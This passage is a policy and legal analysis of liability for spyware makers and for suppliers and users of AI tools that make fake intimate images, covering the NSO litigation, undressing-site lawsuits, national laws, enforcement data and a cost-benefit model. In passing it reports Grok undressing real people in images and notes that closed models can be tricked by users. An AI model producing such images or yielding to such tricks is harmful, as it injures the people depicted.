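WhatsApp's case against NSO, the maker of the spyware Pegasus, shows that a civil court can act against a foreign supplier. In 2019 somebody used WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 of its users. WhatsApp sued NSO in California that October under federal and state hacking laws and for breach of its terms of service.

NSO replied that it only followed its customers' directions and had no part in choosing targets. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, this did not persuade the judge in 2020. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected NSO's claim that it shared the immunity its customers have as foreign states. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that the attacks passed through servers in California, where NSO employees later testified. That gave the court a stronger connection to the case than most victims abroad can offer.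 When journalists from El Salvador sued NSO over Pegasus infections, a district judge dismissed their case because he thought it belonged elsewhere, and they had to appeal to revive it.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable without a trial on that question. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensatory damages and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case* by Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensatory damages, or about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

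The injunction against targeting WhatsApp probably matters more than the money. NSO called it catastrophic when it appealed in November 2025 (Smalley, *NSO Group appeals court order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*, 2025). But it is hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking it through new phishing attempts, which try to trick people into opening malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026).

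Judge Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp's evidence came from a single investigator, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their technical traces. WhatsApp withheld details of his method because NSO and others could use them to avoid detection, and the judge found the remaining evidence insufficient. A lawyer at Access Now said that demanding such disclosures would let the whole industry go unpunished. The judge's position is also reasonable, since NSO can't contest a method it hasn't seen.

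NSO is appealing the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). NSO filed a further brief in August (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026), and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

WhatsApp won its case against NSO because of what NSO did to WhatsApp's servers. Selling a program would not have been enough. NSO was therefore more like a company that runs a hosted image generator than someone who publishes model weights and has no further involvement.

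### Lawsuits against undressing services

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular undressing websites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. He sued under California's law against unfair business practices, arguing that the sites broke state and federal laws on nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The sites' advertising made their purpose easy to show. One presented itself as an alternative to taking a woman on dates. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. The lawsuit reduced access to those sites, though people elsewhere can still use the ones that only blocked Californians.

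Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 for repeatedly advertising undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram after Meta had removed its ads. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had counted more than 8,000 of the ads in the first two weeks of that year. Meta sued over its advertising rules, so it could win without proving that the apps were illegal. There appears to be no public report of a judgment. The ads could have reached so many people only because Meta's review kept approving them, so better review would probably have done more to limit them than the lawsuit.

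California's legislature passed AB 621 in 2025, with Chiu's support, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It expands an existing right to sue over sexual deepfakes to include claims against people who knowingly help to produce or spread them. A company that helps keep an undressing service running, for example by hosting it or processing its payments, is presumed liable if it receives evidence about the service and still supplies it 30 days later. Public prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the violation is malicious. Two days after X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter citing the section of state law that AB 621 had amended. People whom Grok had undressed in images also sued xAI, arguing that Grok's design was defective.

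Other states have written narrower or broader rules:

- Tennessee made it a felony in 2025 to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM.
- Texas has forbidden people since January 2026 to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes.
- A Minnesota bill, as introduced in 2025, would have made anyone who controls an undressing program liable for letting people use or download it to undress an identifiable person, with penalties of up to $500,000 each time.

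The words "sole intent" make the Texas rule easy to evade, because a seller needs only one credible lawful purpose. Minnesota's bill was too broad, since it came close to a capability rule and made no exception for consent.

### Publishing code as protected speech

American suppliers can also argue that the Constitution protects publishing code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that source code can be expression and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

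First Amendment protection for code is limited because code also performs functions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had published a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. Governments can restrict what code does if they have a substantial reason and don't burden much more speech than necessary.

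Model weights have a weaker claim to constitutional protection than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general constitutional right to distribute them. But researchers learn from studying weights, so a court might protect sharing them.

A supply offence is easier to defend than a licensing rule because it applies only to suppliers with a criminal purpose. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) that the Constitution does not protect speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act. A ban on publishing any capable model would be much harder to defend in court than prosecuting someone who published one for making fake nude images of schoolgirls.

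### Volunteers who publish models and adapters

A volunteer who publishes a general image model is in much the same position as the German professor with his network scanners. The model is suitable for abuse, and he knows that some people will abuse it, but neither fact gives it a criminal purpose. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) that gun manufacturers don't aid crimes just by knowing that some dealers sell to criminals. The wording about belief in Britain's section 3A would put the volunteer at greater risk if Parliament had used it for image generators, but the test under section 66I is what a reasonable person would think the generator was for.

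The developer's later conduct could count against him. If he answers a user who asks how to make a fake nude of a classmate with the model, or takes money to adapt the model for that purpose, he starts to resemble Grubbs, whose private replies to customers became evidence against him. A disclaimer would help the developer only if his conduct was consistent with it.

Publishing an adapter that depicts a real person is riskier. If it only draws an actress's face, a court has to judge its purpose from how the publisher presents it. But if the publisher trained it on nude pictures bearing her face, the file itself would show its purpose, as the German court said a program's design can.

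Under American law, a supplier aids a crime only if somebody commits one, and the federal law on non-consensual intimate images of adults punishes publishing them but not making them. Someone who supplies an adapter to a user who makes such images but doesn't publish them may therefore not have aided a federal crime. A separate supply offence, like the British one, doesn't depend on what the user goes on to do.

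### Anonymous, foreign and penniless suppliers

In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind a leading service for making fake nude images, which classmates had used on her photographs. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and its operators were believed to live in Belarus. In January 2026, her lawyers, from a clinic at Yale Law School, were still trying to deliver the court papers.

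Suppliers abroad often depend on domestic payment processors and hosts, which AB 621 requires to act after a warning. This should work best against paid services, which lose income as soon as a processor drops them. It has little effect on a volunteer who posts a free file.

A supplier's poverty matters mainly in civil cases, because damages mean little to a person who owns nothing. Even the $167 million verdict against NSO was reduced to a fraction of that amount. Criminal defendants can be imprisoned whatever their wealth. Huddleston was living in a run-down trailer when he began writing NanoCore, and he earned only enough from it for a modest house, which prosecutors then sought to seize.

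Anonymity is a greater obstacle. Huddleston and Grubbs took thousands of payments and talked to their customers for years, which left investigators a trail and evidence of what the programs were for. Someone who uploads a free adapter once from a throwaway account leaves much less of both. Police may still identify him if the host kept his connection records, or if he trained the adapter on private photographs that only a few people had. Otherwise they are more likely to find somebody who used the adapter, because a victim often knows or suspects who made the pictures of her.

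## Liability for creating and sharing the images

A use rule lets police charge the person who made or shared a fake, whatever tool they used. It also makes it easier to establish whether the person in the picture consented, because a court can ask them. Countries differ mainly in how early the crime begins. This table compares their rules on fake intimate images of adults.

| Law | Requesting or making one | Keeping one | Sharing one |
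|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Both are crimes | No specific offence | Crime |
| Scotland | No specific offence yet | No specific offence | Crime if the sharer intends to cause fear, alarm or distress, or is reckless about it |
| Northern Ireland | No specific offence yet | No specific offence | No specific offence yet |
| United States (federal) | No specific offence | No specific offence | Crime |
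| South Korea | Making one is a crime | Crime, as is viewing one | Crime |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 | States must punish making one only if the maker then publishes it | No requirement | States must punish publishing one if it is likely to cause serious harm |

The UK entries follow *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images (‘Deepfakes’)*, a guide by SWGfL, the charity that runs Britain's helpline for victims of intimate image abuse. The guide reports that the Scottish and Northern Irish governments are considering new offences.

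### Requesting and making

Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act makes it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that they consent. Section 66F makes it a crime to request such an image, under a similar test. SWGfL gives the example of a request in which someone pays a website, or asks a friend, to make a sexual picture of an ex-partner.

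Requesting such an image is a crime even if nobody produces it (Penman, 2026, *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'*). A user may therefore commit an offence even if a hosted generator refuses the request. It is less clear whether typing a prompt into a locally run generator counts as a request, since nobody receives it, but section 66E applies once the image exists.

Parliament passed these offences in June 2025, but ministers did not bring them into force until 6 February 2026. A minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January, the day after X stopped its Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Ronson and Grewal (2026), two criminal lawyers, think the most plausible reason for the delay was political hesitation in a government that wanted to attract AI businesses.

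Magistrates' courts try both offences and can impose a fine or a short prison sentence. Making or supplying a generator of intimate images carries a maximum of three years in prison, so someone who trains an adapter to generate nude images of a colleague faces a longer maximum sentence for the adapter than for the images.

EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, sets a minimum for national criminal laws, and member states have until June 2027 to meet it. They must punish people who publish fake sexual images without consent, or threaten to, but they don't have to punish someone who makes such an image without sharing it. *Ending digital violence*, a policy paper from the pan-European party Volt Europa, calls on them to make creating the images a crime too, as Britain and South Korea have done.

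### Keeping

South Korea has the broadest of these laws. Since 2024 it has punished possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes as well as making and distributing them, with up to three years in prison, according to Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety*. A possession offence helps prosecutors when they find pictures on a phone but can't prove who made them. It also exposes people to prosecution when they have only opened a file in a group chat.

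Britain has moved closer to banning possession of NCII when the images are real photographs. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to copy an intimate image without the person's consent, for example by taking a screenshot of a picture the sender meant to be seen only briefly. SWGfL wants the law to treat all NCII like CSAM, which is already illegal to possess.

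In the United States, the Constitution limits laws against possessing generated CSAM. The Seventh Circuit's decision in August protected possession at home of images that show no particular child, so it doesn't protect a fake of a real classmate. It also doesn't bind courts in Ohio, which is in another circuit. In the US Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*, prosecutors report that a jury convicted an Ohio man of receiving and possessing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse after the judge rejected his free-speech objection.

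### Sharing, and the 48-hour rule

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", meaning a computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. Threatening to publish one is also a crime.

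The Act also requires platforms to give people a way to report intimate images shared without their consent, and to remove those images and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. The commission has warned 12 undressing websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). But the duty applies to images that people have posted, so it has little effect on a site that sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it.

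Free-speech advocates object that the 48-hour deadline for removing reported images is too short and that people could misuse the procedure to censor others (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). A platform that can't check a claim in time may find it safer to delete the picture. Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, but the EU does not.

The US government has also used the Act against whole websites. In June 2026 it seized two sites that published fakes of famous women, including politicians, athletes and several countries' first ladies. Italian authorities had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run the sites. Shultz reports that New York prosecutors later seized eight more domains, which removed all the material he had found that exposed 19 members of national parliaments.

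### Who the EU ban on use leaves out

The EU ban on undressing tools covers using them as well as providing them. Users, whom the AI Act calls deployers, break the ban only if they use a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material", according to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke. A celebrity website that asks for a nude picture of an actress therefore breaks the ban, while an advertising agency that asks for a beach scene and unexpectedly gets a nude does not.

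Euronews (2026) reported in May that the ban would apply to organisations and individuals who intend to make such images. This is true of individuals who act professionally, such as someone who sells fakes to order, but most private users fall outside the ban. Article 3(4) excludes anyone who uses AI in "a personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer. Article 2(10) also exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their activity is "purely personal" and non-professional. Both provisions exempt a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home for his own use.

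If he then posts the picture on a public website, his activity may no longer be "purely" personal, as Article 2(10) requires. Article 3(4) doesn't contain that word, so he may still not be a deployer. Data protection law has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activity, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that it does not cover putting other people's personal data on the internet for anyone to see. Shultz and colleagues argue that sexual fakes of politicians clearly breach data protection law. They blame poor enforcement, which depends on victims' complaints and often involves anonymous or foreign operators.

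Leaving private users out of the AI Act makes some sense, because its enforcers supervise products and companies and are badly placed to investigate what somebody did on a laptop. But it leaves those users to national criminal law, which varies. Italy made distributing a deepfake an offence in October 2025, but police can act only if the victim files a complaint. The Parliament Magazine's *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women's role in the EU* quotes an expert who says many victims don't know the pictures exist.

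### How police find the people who make them

The operator of a hosted generator may have records that identify a suspect who used it. Ronson and Grewal list user identifiers, prompt histories and internet addresses as the records investigators need. They add that operators abroad may not cooperate, and that detection will be exceptionally difficult, "if not impossible", if the user never shares the picture. A locally run generator has no operator to ask, so police depend mostly on what the maker does with the pictures, or on searching his devices for some other reason.

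Police caught the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act because he harassed his victims. A woman in Ohio went to the police after she and her mother received 31 calls and texts in nine days, some with real intimate pictures of her and others with AI-generated ones. Two days later, officers questioned James Strahler, a friend she had once dated, who had been offering her sympathy while sending the messages. He admitted sending them, and a search of his phone showed that he was targeting two other former partners. He had threatened to send fakes to the women's families unless they gave him real nude pictures.

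The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty* reports that Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. The companies behind them may have kept records, but the police identified him without those records. He continued offending after his first arrest, and local police brought in the FBI only after more women had complained. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years. His crimes included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the Take It Down charge can account for only a small part of the sentence.

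Other makers can be identified because they publish their images. In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two more men under the Act. The FBI had identified one, a 51-year-old from New Jersey, by matching his profile picture on a pornography site to driving licence records. The other, a 20-year-old Texan, had allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, including one album based on graduation photographs from a school yearbook. Neither case had reached a verdict when Beck wrote about them. Beck describes the charges as suited to prolific offenders and doubts that they will deter the ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures.

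Selling pictures is riskier still, because the maker has to deal with strangers and take payment. heise online's *England* describes a 27-year-old Englishman who made abuse images of children to order until he unknowingly dealt with an undercover investigator. In 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced him to 18 years for offences that also included encouraging the rape of a child.

Police can find unshared pictures if they already have a reason to monitor somebody. Essex Police supervise Adam Evans, a registered sex offender, under a court order that followed an earlier conviction. In September 2025 monitoring software on his device alerted them that he had used an AI app to access indecent images of children. Officers found 13 images, and a second device that he had failed to register and that the software did not cover. In May 2026 a judge sent him to prison for four years, with three more on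 licence.

A British court went further in 2024, when it barred a sex offender from using AI tools for five years after he had generated more than 1,000 pornographic images of children. The Decoder's *UK cracks down on deepfake abuse with court ruling and new law* describes this as the first known British case of its kind. The order covers text-to-image generators and undressing websites, and it names one open image model. It restricts one person's access to a capability because of what he had done, so it does not restrict artists and researchers. Enforcing it against a locally run generator still requires someone to check his computers.

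### Reports, arrests and deterrence

South Korea publishes the most detailed figures, though few cover what happens after arrest. Police there began a crackdown on deepfakes on 28 August 2024. Reports averaged 12.66 a day in the first four weeks, up from 1.85 before, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. Offending is very unlikely to have increased sevenfold in a month, so most of the rise probably came from victims reporting because they now expected police to act.

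Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* reported that by the end of October, police said their arrests had slowed the trend. But reports of these crimes had peaked at 17.57 a day during intense publicity and would probably have fallen anyway.

| Period | What police counted | Suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Deepfake crimes | 963, of whom 669 were teenagers |
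| November 2024 to October 2025 | All online sex crimes | 3,557, of whom 1,761 were teenagers |
| January to July 2026 | Deepfake crimes | 419 |

The first row comes from Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*, and the total in the second comes from Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). Police took about 6% of the suspects into custody in each of those two periods, and 72 of the 669 teenagers were too young to prosecute. Arrests in the second row rose 47.8% from the year before. Police attributed the rise partly to easier AI tools and partly to the broader law, according to The Korea Herald.

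The figure for 2026 is less than half the number arrested in the first seven months of the crackdown. This is the best available sign of deterrence, but a weak one. It comes from ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a newspaper report, and the two counts may not cover the same offences. Arrests can also fall because police moved on to other work or offenders learned to avoid detection.

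Many of the teenagers may not have considered the risk of punishment. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, told a forum in August that many young suspects had seen the pictures as entertainment for friends and hadn't realised that making them was a serious offence. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) also reports that foreign messaging services and platforms answered only 58% of 26,697 data requests from Korean police. Cho wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, which would make such requests easier. The Council of Europe invited the country to join in 2023.

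British figures point to a problem with enforcement. *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (Police Professional, 2026) cites data obtained by the domestic abuse charity Refuge, which show reports of intimate image abuse still rising while charges remain low. These data cover real photographs as well as fakes. There appears to be no published count yet of prosecutions under sections 66E and 66F. SWGfL reports that most survivors struggle to have their cases investigated, and that some can't identify the perpetrator.

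The nearest thing to a study of deterrence is Shultz's audit of the EU's 27 national parliaments. In July 2026 he searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members and found 138 women (one in 14) and nine men (one in 500) depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. He also tested the method with 100 invented names, and only seven produced results, because they happened to match real adult performers. In a statistical model that included members' sex, age, seniority and politics, exposure was not lower in countries with a law on deepfakes.

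Shultz attributes this to poor enforcement rather than the laws themselves, but his data can't separate the two. Some of the laws were less than two years old, and pictures posted before they passed could still be online. A French law may also do little to deter somebody who posts a French politician's picture from another continent. Countries where the problem was worse may have passed laws first, which would hide any benefit. The finding is good evidence that passing a law doesn't quickly clear the internet of fakes, but we can't infer much from it about whether a law discourages people from making new ones.

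### The audit of the European Parliament

Rochel (2026) reported in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that 119 members of the European Parliament pressed for stricter measures after Shultz published his results. Shultz and colleagues meanwhile repeated the exercise for the European Parliament. Between 26 and 30 September, they ran the members' names through ten custom Google searches, each covering 20 websites, without opening or storing any pictures. Their figure of one woman in six is based on results they sorted into five categories.

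| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images still online | 8 |
| A page with the member's biography or portrait and a link to an undressing tool | 22 |
| An active page under the member's name, raw photographs, or a forum request for fakes | 11 |
| A search result whose content may have been deleted or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that authorities had seized | 26 |

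The category counts add up to more than 50 because many of the affected members fall into several categories. The eight women in the first category are about one in 35 women members, compared with one in six for all the categories together. But the method misses pictures posted without a name or shared in private chats, so the number of women depicted could be well above eight.

The harm can continue after the picture is taken offline. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether.

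Their main criticism of EU rules is that they apply only after the harm is done. That is largely true of the EU's platform rules, the Take It Down Act and Italy's offence. It is less true of South Korea and England, where making the picture is a crime even before anyone shares it. In England, if a woman learns from a friend that a man has made fakes of her, police can investigate him before he posts them. If the fakes are already online, prosecutors can charge the person who made them without proving that he also posted them.

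Criminalising an earlier step doesn't necessarily lead to earlier detection. Strahler's victims went to the police because he had sent them the pictures, and Evans came to police attention because he was already under supervision. A request posted publicly can be easier to detect than a private picture. Researchers at Open Measures found a board on an anonymous forum where users requested fakes of particular women. Daily activity there nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026 before the board closed in May. In England each of those requests could now be an offence, but police would have to get the posters' details from the forum.

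## Whether liability for use prevents more harm than limits on distribution

Police usually find the people who make fake intimate images only after they have sent or posted them. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether governments should concentrate on punishing misuse or also restrict the tools in advance. The answer depends mostly on how much abuse a restriction would stop, how much the threat of punishment would deter, and how much the restriction would burden everyone else.

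### Proposals for where to act

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe misuse as a chain in which somebody obtains the means to do harm, uses them, and causes harm that others then have to deal with. They think rules should usually apply late in the chain, because a platform that can see a finished picture is better placed to tell abuse from art than an official who can see only the generator. They favour restricting the capability itself when later measures work badly, the harm is large, and the restriction would hardly affect lawful users. One of their examples is an app that removes people's clothes in photographs, and they would welcome a restriction that made it worthless.

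To compare restrictions, they multiply two ratios:

(harm from misuse ÷ value of lawful use) × (share of the harm prevented ÷ share of the lawful value destroyed)

One test of a restriction is whether the harm it prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Anderljung and Hazell expect some restrictions on image generators to fail this test. For example, a filter on users' requests might refuse a picture of somebody swimming breaststroke, yet miss a violent scene described indirectly. They prefer invisible watermarks and programs that recognise a generator's pictures, and they want developers to release generators widely only once such safeguards exist.

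In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argue for regulating improper use rather than open development. Developers would be liable for users' actions only if they had built the model to encourage misuse. They point out that closed models also leak and can be tricked by users, and that criminals ignore rules that burden everybody else. They also argue that the danger often lies in acting on information. Somebody who learns how to make a chemical weapon, for example, still needs chemicals and equipment, which governments can control.

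That last argument does not apply to fake intimate images, because the picture itself is the harm and its maker needs nothing else to cause it. Eiras and colleagues also concede that developers cannot recall or repair a published model, and their exception for models built to encourage misuse would allow a supply offence such as Britain's section 66I. They and Anderljung and Hazell could therefore agree on restricting an undressing app, but they disagree about general models that somebody else can turn into one.

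*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) finds that open models add considerably to the existing risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). People could already make fakes with photo-editing software, but an open model tuned to depict a particular person lets even unskilled users make them. Kapoor and colleagues think it infeasible to stop general models from spreading, since many can run on a phone or a laptop, but they consider a crackdown on models tailored to NCII both feasible and justified.

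Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools, but he does not reject them altogether. He expects restrictions to work better if governments also offer monitored, subsidised services, which would keep more users where somebody can audit them. For image generators, this might mean a hosted service on which adults could make nude pictures of themselves after proving their identity. His main proposal is to build checks into AI chips that record large training runs and limit the copying of the most capable models. This would hardly affect somebody who trains an adapter at home on a gaming card they already own, because the job is far too small to be recorded and the card was sold without the checks.

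Campaigners want governments to act earlier than most now do. Shultz and colleagues call legal bans on deepfakes "important but ineffective", because perpetrators are hard to identify and the services that help them still earn millions of euros. They would require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They also want the EU to copy Britain's "failure to prevent" offences. Under British bribery law, for example, a company is guilty if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) similarly finds that American federal protections cover only the channels used to share the images, a small part of the system that produces them.

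Before the EU adopted its ban on undressing tools, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, proposed a compromise for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that would ban only systems without reasonable safeguards. Anyone who removed the safeguards from another provider's model would be liable instead of that provider. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) also puts liability for open-source AI first on whoever adapts it for a particular purpose. This is fair to developers, but it protects victims only if the person who changed the model can be found, and that person may be an anonymous volunteer.

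### A simple calculation

Suppose *N* people would misuse a tool and each would do harm *h*. A limit on distribution stops a share *r* of these misusers, and liability for use deters a share *d*. The limit also does harm *c* to each of *L* lawful users, who lose the tool or have to use a worse one.

The last two columns use invented numbers: *N* = 10,000, *h* = 1, *r* = 0.3, *d* = 0.1 and *L* = 1,000,000.

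| Policy | Total cost | *c* = 0.001 | *c* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | *Nh* | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limit on distribution | *N*(1 − *r*)*h* + *cL* | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Liability for use | *N*(1 − *d*)*h* | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Both | *N*(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*h* + *cL* | 7,300 | 11,300 |

The limit alone does better than liability alone when *N*(*r* − *d*)*h* exceeds *cL*. With these numbers, that happens if each lawful user loses less than 0.002, one five-hundredth of the harm one abuser does. At *c* = 0.005, liability does better even though the limit stops three times as much abuse, because there are a hundred lawful users for every abuser.

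A government can have both rules, however, and liability costs lawful users nothing in this calculation, so it is more useful to ask whether to add a distribution limit to a liability rule. Doing so prevents a further *N*(1 − *d*)*rh* of harm, or 2,700 here, which is worthwhile if *c* is below 0.0027. At *c* = 0.0025, for example, the total cost is 9,500 with the limit alone, 9,000 with liability alone and 8,800 with both, so the limit is worth adding even though it costs more than liability when each is used alone.

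This is closely related to Anderljung and Hazell's test. Let *v* be the value of the tool to each lawful user and *s* the share of that value which the limit destroys, so that *c* = *sv*. Adding the limit is then worthwhile if

(*Nh* ÷ *Lv*) × (*r* ÷ *s*) × (1 − *d*) > 1

Without the factor (1 − *d*), this is their product of two ratios. The better liability works, the less a limit can add.

The calculation assumes that every abuser does the same harm. In practice a limit may stop many casual users but few committed ones, who make far more pictures, so it is safer to treat *r* and *d* as shares of the harm than as shares of the people. The calculation also assumes that people who respond to the limit are as likely as others to be deterred by liability. If the limit would stop everyone whom liability deters, harm with both rules is 7,000 rather than 6,300.

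Gomes's worry about lost oversight can be tested in the same way. If the limit drove the remaining abusers to places where liability has no effect, harm with both rules would again be 7,000, well below the 9,000 with liability alone, before counting the burden on lawful users. Losing oversight is a serious objection only if the oversight was preventing a lot of abuse.

The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of liability, which requires money for police and courts, may expose people to false accusations, and can deter lawful use if the offence is vague. It also leaves out the cost of enforcing a limit on distribution.

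### Evidence on how much liability deters

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied two events in 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, making its enactment almost certain, and one of the largest known forums for sexual deepfakes closed a week later. They tracked new posts at three other sites for about a year. For each site, they estimated how many posts about fakes there would have been without these events, using a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had matched the fakes section beforehand.

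One site's fakes section then received an average of 737 more posts a week than predicted. A request board on another site received 3,294 more a week than predicted, and in a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86% of opening posts asked for fakes. The third site's section for AI-generated material also grew faster than predicted, but its sections for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that for many users "awareness exists, but deterrence does not".

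This is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not quickly reduce activity on these sites, but it does not show that *d* is zero. The two events came too close together to separate their effects, and some of the new posts presumably came from former users of the closed forum. One site's increase began in March, before either event. Image generators were also improving, which would have increased activity in sections for fakes more than in sections for ordinary pornography. The study ended in September 2025, before any court had sentenced anyone under the Act, so it tested the effect of announcing the law more than the effect of enforcing it.

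The other evidence is no more encouraging. Shultz found that politicians in countries with a law against deepfake pornography were no less exposed to it, and South Korea's fall in arrests this year could have several explanations. There is even less evidence on supply offences. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that nobody in England and Wales or the United States has yet been prosecuted under the new laws against generators. A guess of 0.1 for *d* is therefore reasonable, but the true value could be much lower, and better policing could raise it.

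### Evidence on how much a limit stops

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares three generations of one company's open image model. The company trained the first on web pictures that included pornography, removed adult content from the training set for the second, and appears to have included it again for the third. On a large model-sharing site, searches for three sexual terms returned at least 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for the third. Users had published 37,075 sexual versions of the first model and 186 of the second.

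Lawful users also abandoned the second model, so these figures don't establish the enormous *r* they seem to show. Kamachee and colleagues give the ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions as 0.49 for the first generation and 0.20 for the second. That implies about 76,000 non-sexual versions of the first and about 930 of the second, a fall of almost 99%. Many people probably kept using the older model, which was still available. The comparison shows that filtering made the second model much less attractive for sexual content, but it doesn't show how much sexual content, let alone abuse, filtering prevented overall.

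Kamachee and colleagues also argue that safeguards still help once some unsafe models are public. Many of the people who make NCII are unskilled teenagers, so making abusive tools harder to find should stop some of them. The paper cites research concluding that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find the copies. The comparison is imperfect because people who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. The drop in Grok's pictures after X limited them to paying users is more relevant evidence.

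### What happens to *r* after publication

A rule against releasing a model's weights can stop everyone who lacks the means to build or steal an equivalent. Once a developer has published the weights, limits on distribution stop only people who have no copy and cannot easily get one. Weights can spread quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's open language models is downloaded more than three million times a month.

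In the invented example, suppose a limit imposed before release would have stopped 30% of the abuse, but two-thirds of the people it would have stopped now have a copy or know where to find one. Then *r* falls to 0.1, the same as *d*, and the limit alone can no longer do better than liability alone if it causes lawful users any loss. Adding the limit to liability prevents only 900 of additional harm, less than the 1,000 that lawful users lose at *c* = 0.001.

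A limit on distribution can regain some of its value later. New people reach the age at which they might misuse such tools, and most of them have no saved copies of old models. The limit can also still apply to better generators as they appear. Eiras and colleagues expect abusers to lose interest in old open models as closed ones with better safeguards overtake them. This is plausible for people who want convincing video, but an old model that makes believable still pictures may be good enough for years.

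### Differences from intrusion software

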